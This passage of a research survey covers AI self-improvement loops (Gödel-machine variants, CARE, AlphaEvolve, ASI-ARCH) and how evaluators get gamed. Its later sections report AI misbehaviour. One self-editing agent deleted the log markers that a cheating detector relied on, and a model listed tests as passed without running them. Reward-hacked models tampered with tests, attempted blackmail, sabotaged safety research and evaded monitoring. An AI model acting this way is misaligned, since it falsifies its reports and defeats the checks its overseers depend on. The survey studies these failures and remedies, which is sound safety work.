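| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Clade measure | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants do. The clade measure does better in every column, although its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting. To avoid a circular result, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the clade measure. A problem remains, because agents that the search chooses more often have more descendants, and so more chances for one of them to score well, whatever their own skill as editors.

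Using different models for editing and testing may also explain part of the mismatch. In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini was used for the tests. The scores therefore measured how well a harness helped GPT-5 mini solve problems, but the search required an estimate of how well it would help GPT-5 edit code.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the clade measure to choose parents. It draws a random value for each clade, usually close to the clade's pass rate but more variable when there are few results, and picks the highest. After each task, it also decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of the clade measure, which the real system only estimates, would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The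 proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine is clearer in computing time than in scores. Both started from the same agent and had 800 task attempts. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it could edit and test many agents at once.

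A longer run on all 500 tasks raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. To check for overfitting, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting harness on a related benchmark, excluding overlapping tasks. The score there rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, so most of the improvement carried over to tasks the search had not used.

### Better evidence for each edit, and editable editors

In these systems, even a well-chosen parent has to decide what to change based on one agent's failure on one task, and that failure may have many causes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editor compare two tasks attempted by the same agent, or one task attempted by agents from different lines of descent. In the second case, the editor looks for what the other agent did differently and works out how to do the same in its own code, rather than copying the other agent's code.

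They use a simple model to show why this could help. Suppose a failed task points to six possible faults, only one of them real. An editor that picks one at random has a one in six chance of being right. If a second failure has the same cause and shares only two of the six possible faults, the chance rises to one in two. The argument requires the comparison to be sound, because comparing two failures with unrelated causes could lead the editor to blame something that is working properly.

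Liu and colleagues report that changes to the harness alone raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9 per cent with the same finished harness. The 42.5-point rise shows that a model can score far below its ability when its harness is weak. The rise is also far larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's on the same benchmark, but the two systems used different models and starting agents, so the difference does not measure the value of the new kinds of edit.

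Other systems let agents edit more of the improvement process than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can modify their own procedure for making modifications. It calls them fully open-ended and credits them with gains across several domains. STOP did something similar on a small scale, since its improver edited itself. In all these designs, a bad change to the improvement procedure can do more harm than a bad tool, because it affects how the system makes every later change.

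The timing of edits varies too. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent changes its program while it is running, and Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while solving software problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each new version before it can become a parent of later versions.

### CARE: a loop in customer service

A customer-service agent deals with real orders, and its instructions change while it is working, whereas a benchmark resets after every test. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improvement loop at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, in seven regions including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which handled its support conversations, with a cheaper model of its own.

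CARE is a useful contrast with the other systems here because its loop changes the model's weights and leaves the harness to people. The company first trained an open model with 31 billion weights on past support conversations. The loop then works as follows:

1. The new model handles part of the live traffic, and an outside AI model inspects its conversations around the clock for mistakes.
2. For each confirmed mistake, the outside model works out whether the fault lies with the support model or with something else, such as a tool, a written procedure or the harness. The people responsible for those parts repair them.
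3. If the support model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at its first wrong decision and prepares a checked correction.
4. The support model makes that decision again. A second copy of it, acting as teacher, can see the diagnosis and the correction. Training moves the first copy's choices towards the teacher's.
5. The updated model takes a simulated test based on the latest procedures. It goes forward only if its combined score for the simulation and an inspection of the results is at least as good as the current version's. It then has to pass a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve the release.

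Step 2 prevents the model from learning to work around other people's bugs. If a refund tool reports the wrong order status, a model trained to ignore the tool would cause problems once someone fixed it. Procedures also change, so a refund that was correct in March may break the rules in April. Jiang and colleagues therefore judge each mistake by the procedure in force at the time. They also train on examples from several versions of the procedure, so that the model learns to follow the instructions it is given.

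Over five rounds, the share of conversations with confirmed mistakes fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent; the share for GPT-5.4 was 4.60 per cent. This is the most impressive result, but it also needs the most caution, because an AI inspector helps produce the figure and the model trains on mistakes selected through similar inspections. Some of the fall may therefore come from the model learning what inspectors look for, although the system keeps its training examples separate from its test cases.

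The simulated test is harder to pass with a false claim because it checks whether an action such as a refund took place, whatever the model tells the customer. Accuracy on this test rose only from 93.0 to 94.1 per cent, still below GPT-5.4's. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it in the latest period. The company estimates that switching completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5 per cent.

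CARE depends heavily on a different AI model to find and diagnose its mistakes. Each new version of CARE produces new mistakes to learn from and acts as its own teacher. Jiang and colleagues used a different model for diagnosis because a model that diagnosed its own failures could reinforce its errors. They describe CARE as self-improving in its weights and training experience, but not autonomous.

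## AI systems that redesign architectures and training code

Changing a model's network architecture usually means training a new model, because the old weights no longer fit. Faster training software and better chips also come too late to help a model that has finished training. An AI system that improves any of these is therefore improving a successor rather than itself. Chen and colleagues treat this work as a separate category, in which improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". An edit to a harness can take effect within minutes, but a better training program helps only when a company trains its next model, which may be months later.

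The oldest work of this kind is neural architecture search. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used a small neural network to design larger ones. Their program trained each larger network and used its accuracy as a reward, so the small network learned to propose better designs. Later methods needed less computation to compare candidates. But engineers still decided which kinds of layer the search could use and how it could connect them, so it could only rearrange known parts. Language models loosened that limit because they can write new kinds of layer in code.

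### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs of almost any kind. It works as follows:

1. **Set the problem.** An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system can change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an earlier program to edit and several others as examples, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
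3. **Propose an edit.** A language model writes replacements for particular lines. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for large numbers of quick ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. **Test the result.** The system runs the edited program on easy tests first, and only versions that do well go on to harder ones. Testing one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.
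5. **Store it.** The new program and its scores join a database, which supplies later parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of this general kind dated from 1969 and needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by making 15 successive edits to a program that searches for such methods. When Novikov and colleagues made the models edit the original program every time, instead of building on earlier edits, the results were worse.

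AlphaEvolve also produced worse results when it used only a small model, so a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. If AlphaEvolve then helps to produce a better Gemini, the improvement is recursive.

The scoring function in step 1 can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, describes how they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The search is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same idea, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

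### Why a 23 per cent speed-up saved 1 per cent

Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its own infrastructure. Two of these involved kernels, small programs that each perform one heavy calculation on a chip.

| Target | What AlphaEvolve changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for training Gemini | How it divides up large matrix multiplications | Kernel 23 per cent faster, Gemini training time down 1 per cent |
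| Data-centre scheduling | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Attention kernel for running a model | Code that a compiler had already optimised | Kernel 32 per cent faster |
| Circuit in Google's TPU chips | Removed unnecessary bits | No figure given |

The first row shows how a large local gain can shrink. If a kernel takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times faster, the whole run gets shorter by

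saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

Here the saving is 0.01 and s is 1.23, so f is about 0.053. In a 100-hour training run, the kernel would have taken about 5.3 hours before the change and 4.3 hours after it. Reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5.3 per cent of the total training time.

A one per cent saving on a very large computing bill is still worth having. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed for kernel engineering from several months to days. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks, not months.

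The recursive effect is weak, though. Gemini helped shorten the training of later Gemini models, but faster training doesn't make a model better at proposing edits unless Google uses the saved computing for something that does. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each round of this feedback loop takes months.

Small gains can add up. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small changes. Matching one year of that decline would take about 110 separate savings of 1 per cent (0.99^110 ≈ 0.33). The comparison is rough, because the estimates measure how many calculations a model needs, while a faster kernel does the same calculations in less time.

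The chip result was modest too, because Google's standard design tools independently caught the same unnecessary bits later in the process. Google DeepMind's progress report from the following May, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), says that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, but doesn't say how much better the chips are. It also says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, so this is not necessarily a much stronger result than Google's 1 per cent.

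### ASI-ARCH and its 105 designs

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training without changing the network's architecture. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system built to redesign part of a network's architecture.

ASI-ARCH worked on attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier words when it processes a new one. Standard attention compares every word with every earlier word, so a text ten times longer needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so ten times the text takes about ten times the work. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

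The main search used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. One agent read the results of earlier experiments and notes from about 100 research papers, then proposed a design and wrote the code. A second agent trained a small model with that design and fixed crashes. A third analysed the results for the next round. The system ranked each design by

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

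Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The function σ flattens large gains so that no single measure dominates. The AI judge rates qualities such as novelty and elegance. After about 900 experiments, the measured gains were so large that σ flattened most of any further progress, which gave the judge's ratings relatively more weight.

The system also rejected any design whose loss fell more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's. A gain that large probably meant that faulty code was letting the model see the words it was supposed to predict.

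| Size of test model | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| 340 million weights | about 150 | 105 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 5 | final comparison |

The project used about 20,000 GPU hours, half in the first stage. Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art (an earlier count was 106). *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same numbers of experiments and designs, but describes the 105 simply as designs that beat DeltaNet.

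Three-quarters of the designs in the first stage met that standard, so it was not very demanding. In the final comparison, the best design averaged 52.01 per cent across 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet's 51.04. Mamba2, a human-designed rival, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, which is the basis for the claim of "nearly three times" Mamba2's improvement. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points.

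Differences this small are hard to trust. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points below the original on one test of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowered its 14-test average by almost half a point. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search, but only 0.29 on six new ones.

The new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time, which might have closed some of the gap.

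Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that the search found real improvements. They had the system turn its results into general design rules and apply them to three other architectures, which improved by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. Most of the ideas were not new, however. A language model traced about half of the design components to the human research papers and classed 10 per cent as original, or 7 per cent among the best 105 designs.

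ASI-ARCH automated a cycle of architecture research, but none of the new designs became part of o3 or GPT-4.1, the models running the cycle. Using one would have meant training a very large model with a design tested only at 1.3 billion weights.

Later searches have stronger designs to beat. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that its best design, found after testing just 63 candidates, beat Gated DeltaNet and two other recent alternatives. That design keeps two memories and updates the simpler one first, so the second only has to correct the remaining error. The largest model tested also had about 1.3 billion weights.

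### Agents in a training race

Researchers can use the NanoGPT speedrun to compare agents with people on the same work. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record is a new version of the training code that anyone can inspect.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined the contest's history in an April note. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up averaging about 4.6 per cent per record. A METR researcher, with help from an AI coding tool, sorted the records by how original they were. Fairly routine changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the speed-up, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

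Four records credited an AI agent, always alongside a person. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but most recent human records were similar, so four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The records leave out failed attempts, the computing the agents used and how much people helped them.

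Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives more of these details for a related contest to use as few training steps as possible. The AI company left two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to work for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2 per cent below the human baseline of 2,990.

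In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in almost nine days. This closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record of 2,600 steps.

METR later estimated that a 1 per cent speed-up in the original contest takes a person about 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. People spend most of that time on ideas that fail, so an agent that fails often may be working much as the human contributors do.

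A contest on a model with 124 million weights leaves out much of AI development. It covers only the first stage of training, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that the benefits of new algorithms tend to grow with scale, so a small contest may also overlook some of the most valuable ones. Some ideas do transfer to larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting weights that first appeared in the speedrun, later helped to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

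Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies agents to similar work and has sped up nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot. METR cites this as anecdotal evidence of autonomous contributions. In July METR (2026) added that it is hard to judge how large such contributions are relative to human effort, and that people are more likely to report successes than failures.

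Anthropic reports that the speed-up models achieved on its own training-code task rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This is strong evidence that the models got better at the task, but weaker evidence about AI development as a whole, because the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. The speedrun's 31-fold gain came from different code, so the two figures do not show that an agent outdid 36 people. Anthropic's task also comes with a goal and a measure of success, which researchers often have to work out for themselves.

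### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers from the papers during training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

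Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be unusually demanding about a subject they have just studied. The result still fits with the successes above, because software can score thousands of versions of a training program by timing them, while an expert may have to read every answer to an open research question.

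## How repeated cycles change what is being optimised

If a timer alone scores training programs, an edit that makes a program faster by skipping an important step still gets a better score. Every self-improvement loop carries this risk, because it keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Selecting once by a slightly wrong score usually does little harm, but in a loop each round builds on the changes that earlier rounds kept, so a small error in the score can eventually affect how the whole system develops.

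### Four kinds of evaluator

The ranking of evaluators by Chen and colleagues has four levels, shown here from the most reliable to the least.

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks a proof line by line | Few tasks come in a form it can check |
| Execution feedback | A suite of software tests | Wrong code can pass an incomplete suite |
| Learned judge | A reward model or an AI judge | It makes mistakes that a system can learn to exploit |
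| The model's own signals | Its confidence, or agreement among its answers | Cheap to produce and the easiest to game |

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a self-improvement loop can run against one indefinitely without storing a false result. The loop could still store thousands of pointless results, because the checker doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Software tests are weaker, since a function that should sort any list can pass by handling only the lists in the test file. Chen and colleagues expect systems to eventually find a way around any fixed benchmark.

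AI judges can rate essays and other work that has no test suite. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which such judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. The same judges favoured long answers and ones they had written themselves, and the order of the answers affected their choices.

A loop at the bottom of the ranking may have nothing to learn from. In one experiment the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

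The most reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks. This is a problem for AI research because researchers can't use a test suite to choose which experiment to run. AI judges are a poor substitute so far. When twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals, they were consistently too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound.

### The gap between producing and checking an answer

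Grading your own work can help if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but solving one takes much longer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much language models benefit from this difference. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that produces the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is average accuracy. When a model grades itself, f and g are the same. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct, but 46 per cent of those it marks as correct actually are. The gap is 6 percentage points. If the model judges its own answers no better than chance, the gap is zero, and training on the selected answers teaches it nothing about which answers are correct.

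Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics problems, filtering the smallest models' answers did not improve accuracy under nearly any method of checking, even though some of the answers were right. On trivia, model size made little difference. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, and filtering raised this by less than a third of a percentage point. A model that has never learned a fact also lacks the knowledge to check its guess.

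On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-weight model got only 8.8 per cent right, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although a simple procedure can check a sudoku. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of mathematical checking during training but little sudoku checking. So a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

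Song and colleagues also had models check one another. The gap widened when the checker was stronger and narrowed when the answerer was stronger, because a stronger answerer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. If a loop improves the system but leaves its learned judge unchanged, the judge should therefore become less useful each round.

Having the improving model do the grading did not solve the problem. In models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training. Part of the smaller models' gain in the first round came just from learning to put the answer in the required format.

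### A noisy test gets worse as improvements run out

In the earlier example of 300 proposals, the test never missed a real improvement, but it passed 5 per cent of the useless changes, and these filled the system. Suppose the test also misses one real improvement in ten, and only one proposal in 100 is a real improvement. Out of every 10,000 proposals, 90 real improvements and 495 useless changes would pass, so only about 15 per cent of the accepted changes would be real improvements.

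In general, if p is the share of proposals that are good, s is the share of good proposals that pass, and e is the share of bad proposals that pass, then

share of accepted changes that are good = ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

A loop is likely to use up its easy improvements first, so p should fall over time. If it falls to one in 1,000, fewer than 2 per cent of the changes that the same test accepts will be good, so the test will no longer be good enough.

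With the original numbers, requiring proposals to pass a second test as well raises the share of accepted proposals that are good from 15 to 77 per cent, if the two tests' mistakes are independent. Repeating the first test doesn't help if a fixed flaw causes its mistakes, because the same bad proposals will pass again.

Song and colleagues found some of this benefit even when one model did all the checking. The model gave fairly different verdicts when asked to check an answer in different ways. For the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, two methods produced gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points when used alone, and a gap of 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

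### Goodhart's law, measured

In this arithmetic, bad proposals pass by chance, but a loop that searches hard enough will start to find proposals that score well because the evaluator is wrong about them. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, because having people rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its choices, using up to 90,000 comparisons. This let them select answers by proxy score and measure how the true score changed.

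One method was best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means a harder search. To describe how far the search has moved from the original model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the system after selection gives it with probability π(y), then

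KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model chose between two answers with equal probability and the new system always gives the first, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the true reward closely followed

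true reward = d(a − bd)

The constant a reflects how quickly selection helps at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors start to cost. The starting model's reward is set at zero. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

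The true reward peaks at d = 2. At d = 4, the search produces answers no better than the original model's. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. In this example, choosing among six answers already gives three-quarters of the possible benefit.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the results well. With larger proxies trained on more data, the search could go further before the true reward fell. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. When the answering model had 6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same d.

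Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score would then be real, so searching harder would waste effort but still raise the true reward. For the true reward to fall, the search must be finding answers on which the proxy's errors are more systematic.

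Training by reinforcement learning showed a similar rise and fall, although the formula was slightly different:

true reward = d(a − b log d)

Developers often try to prevent the fall in true reward with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting point, though they warn that other settings could change this result.

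*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as the direct preference optimisation in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop. Correcting for the length of the answers did not remove the problem, and may have made it worse. This study treated GPT-4's preferences as the truth, so both papers measure the damage using a model in place of people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a formula for its effect. It treats the data and the distance from the starting model as separate budgets.

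Both sets of experiments covered a single run of training or selection against a proxy, but a loop runs many times, and the distance can add up. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Limiting each version to a small move from the previous one therefore does not limit the total distance, and ten such rounds against the same proxy could go well past the peak.

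### When the evaluator changes too

The obvious remedy is to retrain the evaluator as the system changes. This can work if people or another outside source supply the new labels, because the evaluator then learns about the kinds of answer that used to fool it. If the system itself supplies the labels, the evaluator learns the system's mistakes as part of the standard it applies.

Some loops need no answer key because they reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions many times each. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent. Its average accuracy is 54 per cent. If training continues until the model always gives its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70 per cent and agreement to 100 per cent. But the model now never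 answers the other 30 questions correctly, and the agreement score does not measure this loss.

The evaluator in this loop changes without anyone editing it. The majority answer comes from the current model, so every round of training strengthens whatever consensus already exists. Chen and colleagues describe work on self-rewarding training which found that rewards tied to a model's confidence were consistently too high for its most confident mistakes. In another case, a model that answered questions about images was rewarded for consistent answers and learned to ignore the images.

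People can also change an evaluator for the worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users often like being agreed with, so the ratings partly measured how much an answer pleased them. People chose and released this update, but a closed loop that trained each new version on ratings of the last one could repeat the mistake every round.

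An automated system can sometimes correct this kind of drift. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, candidates began to set record scores on the system's internal measure while their results on an outside measure stayed flat. The system then began counting a high internal score against a candidate. Its final model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. The correction depended on having an outside result for comparison, which a loop that rewards self-agreement doesn't have.

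### When the system alters the evidence

An unchanged evaluator can still fail if the system it evaluates controls the records it reads. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose underlying model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one log, the model listed six software tests as passed when it had not run any.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. Their code put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2. It earned the first point for having no imitated calls and the second for using real tools every time it called the model.

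Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. One of them removed the markers from the log, although the agent had been instructed not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, even though the imitated tool calls remained. Agent 96, from a line that tried deleting tool results when no tool had run, had found a partial solution but scored 1.67, so selection by score alone would favour agent 114, which had disabled the check.

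The agents could not see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it, so hiding the code reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. In a comment in the edited code, the agent described the change as a switch to a structured format, and it may have been trying to tidy up the log. A loop that selects by score will keep such an edit whatever the reason for it.

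A test that measures outcomes, such as the simulated test in Keeta's customer-service loop, is harder to defeat in this way. Nobody changes that test once it includes the latest procedures. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a model with a different method, preference optimisation, on a small batch of corrected mistakes. The resulting model handed customers over to a human almost immediately, which avoids many errors but leaves the work undone, and it passed only 15.1 per cent of the simulated cases.

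### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write the expected test results into their code or tamper with the tests. Some do this after being told not to. In one benchmark the overview cites, the agent gave an explicit written rationale in 72 per cent of reward hacking cases, often presenting the trick as legitimate problem-solving. In the other 28 per cent, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would find no such rationale.

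An experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that learning to cheat on one kind of task can lead models to misbehave elsewhere. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with tests that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results: the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. The training had not directly rewarded any of this behaviour. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

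Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before any test ran or by storing the expected answers in the code. After 24 training steps, the models cheated almost every time.

They then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model learns that its owners plan to install a system to detect misaligned behaviour, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop them. In another, a trading assistant will gain influence if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and it could invent a violation. Misalignment rose at about the point in training when cheating began, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

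This is useful independent support for Anthropic's result, but it comes from one model, with four or five runs per condition. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the behaviour, so the measurement is subject to its errors.

Anthropic later tried something similar on a larger scale. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 post, describes Hacker-Opus, a model the size of the company's Opus models. Researchers deliberately trained it on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader. This pattern is narrower than general malice and perhaps harder to catch, because such a model could pass any safety test that doesn't seem to offer a reward.

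### Permission to cheat, and other remedies

The most effective remedy in Anthropic's 2025 experiment was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but this affected their other behaviour less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the reported reduction in this wider effect, called emergent misalignment, as 75 to 90 per cent.

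Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example of this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Permission to cheat may likewise account for the cheating, which leaves less pressure on the model to become generally untrustworthy.

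Later tests have mostly supported the method. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated, but they scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, so the method may depend on the model or the training.

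A more serious problem is that the misalignment may still be there and reappear when something triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. All three made models look safe on standard questions, but the misbehaviour returned when a question resembled the bad training data.

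Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison and the rest ordinary. Asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model never gave a harmful answer. When the question included "in the maritime industry", 4.3 per cent of the answers were harmful. After training on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent normal conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. That rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not remove the effect.

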